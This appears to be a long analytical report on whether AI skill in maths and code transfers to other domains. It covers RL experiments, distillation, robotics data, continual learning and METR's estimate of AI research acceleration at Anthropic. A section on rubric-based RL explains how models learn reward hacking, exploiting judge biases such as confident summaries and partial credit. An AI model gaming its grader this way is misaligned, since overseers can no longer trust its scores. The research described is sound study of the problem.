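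Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the reasoning is across domains. Mathematics and code proceed by exact steps in a fixed notation, while legal and medical questions often require judgment based on incomplete or conflicting information. They also found that training on knowledge-heavy subjects improved mathematics, and suggest that looser reasoning includes exact reasoning. The pretraining hypothesis explains this result just as well, since mathematics seems to improve after training on nearly anything.

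### Better reasoning or better formatting

Some apparent transfer is only the model learning to present its answers properly. The science test in the table above, GPQA, gives four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Before mathematics training, the model scored about 10%, presumably because many of its responses contained no usable answer. Training raised its score by nine points, but the score was still below the guessing rate, so the gain is poor evidence that the model learned any science from mathematics.

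The same problem affects a study in which mathematics training appeared to help with puzzles and harm coding. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version straight from pretraining and an instruct version that developers had already taught to follow instructions. After training on 10,000 mathematics problems, the base model's average on two puzzle tests rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, while its coding average fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Coding averages fell in all six mathematics runs.

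Most of the puzzle gain came from Zebra puzzles, a kind of logic grid, on which the base model's score rose from 0.3% to 21.5%. But the instruct model scored 31.5% on them before this training, and mathematics training reduced its score to 29.7%. The base model probably already had much of the ability needed but wasn't answering in the required form. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are better evidence of transfer because both versions improved, the base model from 17.9% to 26.7% and the instruct model from 10.1% to 25.0%.

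The damage to coding is also less clear than the average suggests. The base model's score fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on one programming test, MBPP, but rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on another, HumanEval. The MBPP prompt included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt had none, so the training may have changed how the model responds to examples more than how well it programs. Li, Pan and colleagues found that scores dropped severely when the prompt template in testing differed from the one in training. Experiments are better evidence for forecasters if they start from an instruct model or, like that of Cheng, Hao and colleagues, train until the early gains from formatting are over.

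### Forgetting

Training in one domain can also make a model lose ability in another, which researchers call forgetting. How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. In RL, it wrote its own solutions, which were checked only against the correct answers.

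| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two methods did about equally well at mathematics but had very different effects in other domains. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards another model's wording throughout each solution, while RL only makes some of the model's own answers more common, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that RL shifted the model's word probabilities much less than supervised fine-tuning did, and that many of the words RL affected most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

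The paper's summary measure makes the transfer from RL look larger than it was. It divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics, and is about 80% for other kinds of reasoning. Most of that comes from one planning test, ACPBench. Because the untrained model scored only 10.7% on it, a rise to 65.4% counts as a gain of more than 500%. Without that test, the measure would be about 15%.

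RL can also cause forgetting, and the order of training affects how much a model forgets. Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on several domains, either one after another or all at once. They measured these runs separately from the runs in the earlier table, so the scores differ from the ones there.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
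| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

In the worst sequence, the model trained on logic last, yet did far worse at it than a model trained only on logic. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn, because there was no later training that could have made the model forget it. One possible reason is that RL reduces the variety of answers a model tries, which leaves later training with fewer good ones to reinforce. Mixing the domains avoided the problem and produced the best results for science and logic.

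### The same data in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that whether training in one domain helps or hurts performance in others can depend on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse.

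| Test | Change in Qwen | Change in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 points | −4.3 points |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

The two models differ in more than their family, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so Qwen had more to gain from better formatting. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, gaining 2.0 points on MATH500 compared with Qwen's 11.9. Still, formatting alone would not explain why Qwen got worse at using tools while Gemma got better.

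The Qwen half of the experiment nearly repeats the RL run by Huan and colleagues, with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. After training, the two groups' models scored almost the same on ACPBench, 65.4% and 66.1%. But Huan and colleagues measured the untrained model at 10.7%, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured it at 54.3%, so similar training appears to add 55 points in one paper and 12 in the other. The two groups also disagree on the direction of change for IFEval and HaluEval, where the newer experiment found losses.

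Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how one set of problems could have opposite effects. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL on mathematics favours the strategies that work there, and the preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the idealised limit, the model drops every other strategy and keeps its original preferences among those that remain. If S is the set of favoured strategies and M the set that works on the new task, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

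P(after) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S)

where P₀ is the probability before training. Imagine a task that yields to search or estimation but not to algebra or guesswork, and suppose that mathematics training favours algebra and search.

| | Search (works) | Estimation (works) | Algebra (fails) | Guesswork (fails) | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 40 / (40 + 10) = 80% |
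| Model 2 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 20 / (20 + 30) = 40% |

Model 1 improves because training stops it from guessing. Model 2 gets worse because it stops estimating, which was its best method for this task. The theory combines the two explanations from the earlier studies by proposing that pretraining supplies the strategies training can favour, and that similarity between problems determines how far a preference spreads. The new claim is that similarity can do harm if the favoured strategies are wrong for the new task.

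The experiments partly support the theory. An AI classifier sorted Qwen's 16 attempts at each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, as the theory predicts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

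Giving the models many more attempts tests whether RL adds ability or only draws out what they already have. RL raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 90% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 83%. RL had made correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that RL widened the range of Zebra puzzles their models could solve. The claim that RL only draws out existing ability therefore fits mathematics better than it fits tasks that pretraining barely covers.

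### Copying skill between models

A company can also pass skills from one model to another by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each word. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the word minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a word a 60% chance and the student gives it 30%, the score is +0.69 and the student becomes more likely to use it. The answer does not have to be correct, and problems that the teacher could never solve were as useful for training as problems it always solved.

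Students trained only on mathematics problems came close to their teacher's level in programming and science as well when the teacher was related, meaning that both models had developed from the same base model. With an unrelated teacher, most of the improvement stayed in the domain of the training problems. An unrelated 14-billion-parameter teacher was better at mathematics than a related 7-billion-parameter one but produced a much weaker student. During training, the student's likely next words became more similar to a related teacher's, but not to an unrelated teacher's. This suggests that a related teacher changes the student's behaviour as a whole.

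Weaknesses spread in the same way. When a related teacher was worse at science than its student, the student's science score fell, even though all the training problems were in mathematics. Using separate teachers for separate domains didn't prevent this. The student's scores across all domains moved towards those of whichever teacher had the larger share of the problems. In one case, giving the mathematics teacher more problems made the student worse at mathematics, because the science teacher was related to the student and was very good at mathematics.

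The teacher already had the programming and science skills that its students acquired, so these results can't show that progress in mathematics creates ability in a domain where no model has it. Distillation could help a company transfer a breakthrough to its next model without retraining that model in every domain, but a lagging domain would still need a capable teacher model first.

### From small models to frontier systems

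The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters. Frontier systems are far larger, and their developers train them on many domains at once. Either difference could change how much transfer occurs.

The evidence gives little reason to expect more transfer in larger models. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that as models grew, their gains inside the training domains increased more than their gains outside. But this second result is noisy. In one family of coding models, RL lowered outside scores by 23 points at 7 billion parameters and raised them by 24 points at 14 billion. The sizes tested are also too close together to extrapolate to frontier models. If the pretraining hypothesis is right, a much larger model may have learned enough about rarely covered subjects for RL on mathematics to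 improve its performance on them too.

Longer training has less predictable effects outside the training domain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores during mathematics RL and estimated that each doubling of the computation added about 3.9 points on the 2024 AIME, 3.2 on planning and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. When they extended the training to nearly twice the computation, the curves predicted the mathematics scores well and the coding and planning scores less reliably. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widened during training, then levelled off.

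Training on a broad mixture of domains can evidently improve several of them together, without the losses that training in sequence may cause. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues combined their six sets of 3,000 problems, the model matched or beat the single-domain models on each domain's tests. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics set used by Cheng, Huang and colleagues raised Qwen's score on competitive programming from 23.6% to 30.2%, and its score on the 2024 AIME from 33.1% to 46.2%.

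Whether training on many domains helps in domains outside the mixture is much less certain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained two final models on all six domains and compared them with open models trained mainly on mathematics or science. Averaged over 17 tests, their 7-billion-parameter model led by 7.9 points and their 32-billion-parameter model by 6.7, but 15 of the tests came from the six training domains. On the other two, IFEval and the mixed benchmark LiveBench, the smaller model scored slightly below the best comparison model. The larger one tied on IFEval and led by 5.5 points on LiveBench.

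Training on a domain directly made a far greater difference. One 32-billion-parameter model that had been trained on mathematics scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34.9% for the six-domain model, but only 0.5% on Zebra puzzles. The six-domain model, which had been trained on such puzzles, scored 45.2% on them. AI may therefore improve quickly in a lagging domain if companies can add it to the training mixture, even if training on mathematics or code barely helps. The domains most likely to delay superintelligence are those in which companies can't easily produce suitable problems and score the answers.

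## Why some domains lag: checking, data and the physical world

Four obstacles can keep a domain out of the training mixture. Judging results may be slow or expensive, examples of good work may be scarce, the work may depend on things people learn in a particular job, or it may require a body. Many lagging domains have several of these problems, and nursing has all four.

### Results that are costly to judge

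A computer can check a proof in a formal language such as Lean step by step, even if the proof is too long for a person to read. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Mowshowitz reports that the Lean version originally ran to 17.4 million lines. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer, take seconds, but a program can pass them and still be wrong.

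A business strategy may take five years to succeed or fail, and even then the company can't tell how another strategy would have done. An essay takes minutes to read, but competent readers disagree about how good it is. When Google released Gemini Neon in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called it great at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had been testing models on detective fiction, preferred OpenAI's Astra for that genre but still found it very hard to get good prose from any model.

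RL needs many thousands of verdicts, far more than expert readers could supply. Rubric-based RL gets them from another AI model. Someone writes a list of criteria for each problem, with a weight for each, and the judge model decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for mentioning a side effect. An answer that does the first and third scores 7/10.

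Small errors by the judge can do a lot of damage. Suppose eight answers all deserve 0.6, but the judge gives two of them 0.7 because they end with a confident summary. GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, so those two get a signal of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the two had been right and the rest wrong. The model then learns to write confident summaries. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better.

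Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem in medicine and science. They trained models against one judge, then had three leading models from different families score the results. With a weak judge, the training score rose a lot, but the gains did not carry over to the other three judges' scores. The trained models got credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for content they had only implied, and for answers that were just on the right topic. A stronger judge greatly reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The rubric had left out some of what makes an answer good, which applying it more carefully could not fix. All these judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't establish which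 answers doctors would prefer.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar divergence between the training judge and a stronger one. It is hard to write specific, checkable criteria for every problem in a large dataset, so some end up generic. The paper's partial remedy is a one-line change to the reward that needs no extra judging. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the judge to study how a model comes to exploit them. In ordinary training, this exploitation is hard to detect because nobody knows the biases beforehand.

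Judges may improve along with the models, and a better judge did help Mahmoud and colleagues, but the model in training also gets better at finding the judge's mistakes. Businesses face the same difficulty when they use simulations as a cheap judge. Colgate has replaced some of its market research with AI models simulating consumers and claims 90% accuracy. Mowshowitz expects this to work for individual questions but to produce very dumb mistakes if a company optimises too hard against the simulated consumers.

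Another hope is that skill learned on checkable tasks will generalise to tasks that are harder to check. The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that the great effort put into this has not been "hugely paying off", and that models still have worse judgment than an intern in many parts of software engineering. This is one observer's impression, but it is consistent with the experiments on small models, where skill in mathematics transferred only weakly.

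### The parts of research taste that can be scored

Research taste is partly checkable. An AI company has records of many past experiments, so it can hide the results and ask a model which of two changes worked better. It can also let a model propose experiments, run them all and reward the proposals that succeed. If the company ran eight proposals for each of 1,000 problems, the 8,000 experiments would cost $80,000 at $10 each and $800 million at $100,000 each. This kind of training therefore suits small experiments, and a model trained on them may learn to favour ideas that work only at small scale.

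Scoring whether a question was worth asking is much harder. The answer may take years, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. Past records don't solve this, because they cover only the ideas researchers chose to try. A company could ask senior researchers to rate proposals, or give their criteria to a judge model, but it would then be rewarding proposals for looking promising to the judge.

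Evidence on how much taste current models have is mixed. Models reportedly failed to design useful AI evaluations for METR, but Piper found that Google's latest models picked out valuable points from an experiment's results and sometimes suggested follow-ups she hadn't thought of. These findings are compatible because it is easier to suggest a next step from existing results than to design a useful evaluation from scratch. Forecasters who expect a SAR soon are relying on the scorable parts of taste being enough, or on the rest coming from generalisation.

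### Scarce training data

When pretraining barely covers a domain, a model may succeed too rarely for RL to begin, so a company first has to buy examples from people who are good at the work. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes data companies advertising for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

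People learn from far fewer examples than models do. Patel calculates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion tokens and a million times as much at 200 trillion. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and a model's training covers far more subjects than any person learns. But if models need this much data, each new domain requires its own large dataset, and progress in coding does little to reduce that requirement.

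Data can be hard to find even for work that millions of people do, such as office work. When XLANG Lab and collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, they found that organisations rarely publish complete workflows, because these contain sensitive data or depend on private software. The public material was mostly introductory tutorials, so a small team of trained annotators had to create about 90% of the tasks. When the researchers asked a language model for tasks, it proposed unrealistic files and strings of unrelated steps, with loopholes that would let an agent score without doing the work.

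Patel adds in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A company can copy a software project a thousand times and let a thousand agents attempt the same change, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason computer use has lagged behind coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He also mentions the shortage of good visual data and the space video takes up in a model's context window, which holds the text and images the model can consider at once.

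The usual solution is to build working copies of websites. XLANG Lab and collaborators built 31, including email, banking and team chat. This takes a lot of labour now, but much of it is programming, so better coding models should reduce the work. Progress in a leading domain can therefore help a lagging one without any direct transfer of skill. Better coding models should help most with simulating software, because code fully determines its behaviour. A simulated customer or patient is only as good as the model of human behaviour behind it, which a programmer can't improve by writing more code.

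Deployment could supply much of the missing data. Users bring real tasks, correct mistakes and abandon answers that don't help. Patel thinks AI companies are wasting their most valuable data by not learning from these interactions. Privacy agreements limit what companies can keep, and an abandoned conversation doesn't clearly show whether the answer helped, but the data would at least reflect the work that people want done.

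### Context and learning on the job

Some work is hard because nobody writes down what the worker needs to know. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent submitting an expense claim must read the company's rules, match receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, notice an email that changes the claim halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task in the benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

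Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent's score s on a task runs from 0 to 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the benchmark's two summary measures for N tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that scores 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on four tasks has a partial score of 60% but a full completion rate of 25%. The last column below shows the average score on the tasks that an agent did not finish, calculated from these two measures.

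| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

XLANG Lab and collaborators describe full completion as a hard "last mile", but an average of 43% suggests that many unfinished tasks were much further from done. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents could operate the programs well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final checks. On the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. The new benchmark's scores are dated because companies have released stronger models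 since June 2026, but the difference between the two benchmarks is a reason not to assume that an agent can do a whole job because it can do the parts.

An employee who files such a claim every month learns the rules once, but an AI model starts each session with the same weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Patel notes that new employees are often not worth their cost for six months or more, so a worker who never got past the first day would be of limited use. Models lack the ability to keep learning as they work, which is called continual learning.

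A model could learn from each task by changing its weights, but it might then forget what it learned earlier. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw this sudden "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see it in large ones. The human brain may avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus and changing the neocortex more slowly. Training on a mix of domains can also prevent forgetting, but a model can't train on tasks it hasn't encountered yet.

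AI companies currently work around this by storing notes as text and inserting them into the model's context when they seem relevant. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls the results "janky" because Claude's memory often brings up something irrelevant. A longer context window might be enough. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about two million words, which seems feasible to store, although screens and meetings would add much more. It is less clear whether a model could use six months of notes as well as a person uses six months of practice.

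Experts disagree about how hard the problem is. In 2025 Patel thought solving it would take more than a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By August 2026 agents were still relying on notes. In October Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Javed took a more radical position in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is too complex for any simulator, so AI must keep learning from experience, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The two have founded a company to build such systems, and Sequoia is an investment firm, so a large-scale demonstration would be more persuasive than their confidence.

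Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that models are less productive in real jobs because they lack some learning abilities. He changed his date because he expects automated AI research to remove such obstacles. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, goes further in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans little chance of competing with it. If he is right, the lack of on-the-job learning would delay AI's usefulness in particular jobs more than it delays superintelligence.

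### Physical action

TED-AI and superintelligence are defined by cognitive tasks, so slow progress in robotics need not delay either. Physical work still affects the forecast because some cognitive work in biology, engineering and medicine depends on physical experiments. Robotics is also a useful test of how quickly AI can enter a domain that has very little data of its own.

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody had a comparable record of robot movements, so developers usually pay operators to steer robots through tasks. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites EgoMimic, a project in which people could record 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands but only 135 with a robot. A robot trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, compared with 74 for one trained on three hours of robot data.

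*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well recordings of people could replace robot data in training models that take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. The researchers, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, fitted people with head and wrist cameras, tracked their hands, and trained the model on those movements as though the person were another kind of robot. Each test involved a home, a set of objects or a rule that appeared only in the human recordings.

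| Task | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The human recordings helped only when the model had already trained on robot data from many places and tasks. Small experiments may therefore miss transfer that appears at a larger scale. Human recordings were also only a partial substitute for data from the robot itself. In a separate comparison on table clearing, the model scored 25% with human recordings and 65% with the robot's own data.

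Developers have since used far more human video. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, which combined 20,854 hours of first-person video with about 50 hours of specially matched human recordings and four hours of robot data. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000, or about 9.5 points per doubling. If that rate continued, reaching 95% would take roughly 115,000 hours. Progress may well slow as completion approaches 100%, and EgoScale's robot hand was shaped much like a human one. But it is possible to gather that much video, since *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that another project, Dyna-2, has already used a million hours.

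Pretraining on human video can greatly improve a robot's performance on simple tasks. *HumanScale* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on placing a cup, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping. The pretraining raised its success rate from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from zero to 90% with unfamiliar ones.

Skills can also pass from one robot to another. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a Physical Intelligence model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The model could also learn a new task, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a person's step-by-step instructions in everyday language. It often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and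 in 60% to 80% of attempts at new ones. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data they can't always be sure a task is new.

Better models for reading text and images do not reliably make better robot controllers, so a rising score on a general benchmark is little evidence of progress in robotics. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned a range of these models into robot controllers and tested them in simulation. Starting from one of these models consistently worked better than training a controller from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it controlled a robot. In some environments, the older Kosmos-2 beat the stronger Qwen2.5-VL. The weak point was the part of the model that processes images, and training that part on robot control helped.

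Robot developers are also reducing the amount of new data and supervision each task needs. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning could improve precise movements with a few hours of data. It also reported that a new memory system let robots carry out tasks longer than ten minutes, which is still a small part of a working day. Both reports are the company's descriptions of its own work.

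Laboratory work requires physical skill as well as knowledge, and AI already has plenty of the knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it.

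That was four people against five, too few to distinguish a large harm from a large benefit. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Other results slightly favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

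The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial measured how much novices gained from AI, not how well AI could direct an expert or a robot, and the models are now out of date. It is still good evidence that models with expert-level scores on biology tests did not give novices comparable help in the lab.

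### Lags in capability and lags in adoption

AI lags in capability when it can't do the work even with all the files, tools and permissions it needs, and in adoption when it can do the work but people don't use it. The two are easy to confuse. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, or roughly $350 per completed task, because about four in five attempts failed. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for $80, and the employer wouldn't have to find out which attempts had failed. A company that declined to use the agent would look slow to adopt AI, but the cause would be the agent's lack of capability.

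Adoption can also rise much faster than capability. Mowshowitz reports that purchases through AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base, as agents became good enough to be worth using for ordinary customers. A modest improvement can have this effect if the product starts to save more trouble than it causes. Capability can also rise faster than adoption. In Mowshowitz's summary of the Christiano interview, Christiano describes data consistent with a doubling in the pace of AI progress over the previous six to 12 months, but the discussion also covers why revenue growth is slowing.

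Superintelligence is a threshold of capability, so a law that requires a human signature on a prescription does not by itself change when it arrives. But slow adoption can delay capability if it limits the data available for training. For example, a hospital that keeps AI away from its patient records withholds data that later models could learn from.

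## AI research as the route from coding to everything else

Several of the obstacles in the slower domains are research problems, such as how to train models on fewer examples, grade their work in ways that are harder to game, or let them keep learning on the job. If AI can do this research, it can improve in those domains even if no skill transfers to them directly from coding.

1. AI takes over most of the coding in AI research.
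2. It goes on to run the experiments, and later to choose which ones are worth running.
3. Research speeds up, and the better models it produces speed it up again.
4. The faster research supplies the methods and data that the other domains lacked.

Anyone who accepts this argument should watch AI research more closely than any other domain, and worry much less about whether training on code makes a model better at negotiation.

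There is less evidence for each successive step. Coding has clearly changed. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The second step has only begun, because Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Almost none of the fourth step has happened yet.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the third step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

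Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, and measures of the computing power used in training. METR also saw headcounts, lines of code, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff, but the most sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic withheld a few items altogether. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so METR's conclusions rest on records and interviews.

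| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | About 2x | 1.3x to 3x would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index (AECI) since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x (95% interval) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | | 1.1x to 2.9x |
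| The same growth with every developer's models included | 1.4x | |
| Share of the current acceleration caused by AI | About 80% | Substantial uncertainty |

The first row is the judgment of most of the METR staff on the project, based on all the evidence, including what they could not publish, though some of the team disagreed. The second row is a statistical estimate from benchmark scores. By that measure, Anthropic gained about as much in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

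Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7x when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

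Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at its old rate. A forecast would then apply the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas a lasting increase in the rate would add an extra year's worth of historical progress every year. The internal models make a lasting increase more plausible, although they cover only a few months.

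METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

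METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It is not confident of this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### How far to trust the estimate

The 95% interval for the AECI estimate covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks. Varying the assumed spread produces estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration.

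METR gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4x for all developers together. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's recent progress would look faster than it was.

A slow baseline would have a similar effect. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If unusual trouble slowed the company in the early period and it would normally have gained 13 points a year, the ratio to its normal rate is only about 1.5. METR says there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low.

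AECI also concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, which includes most of the work needed in the lagging domains. But 2x could be too low, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

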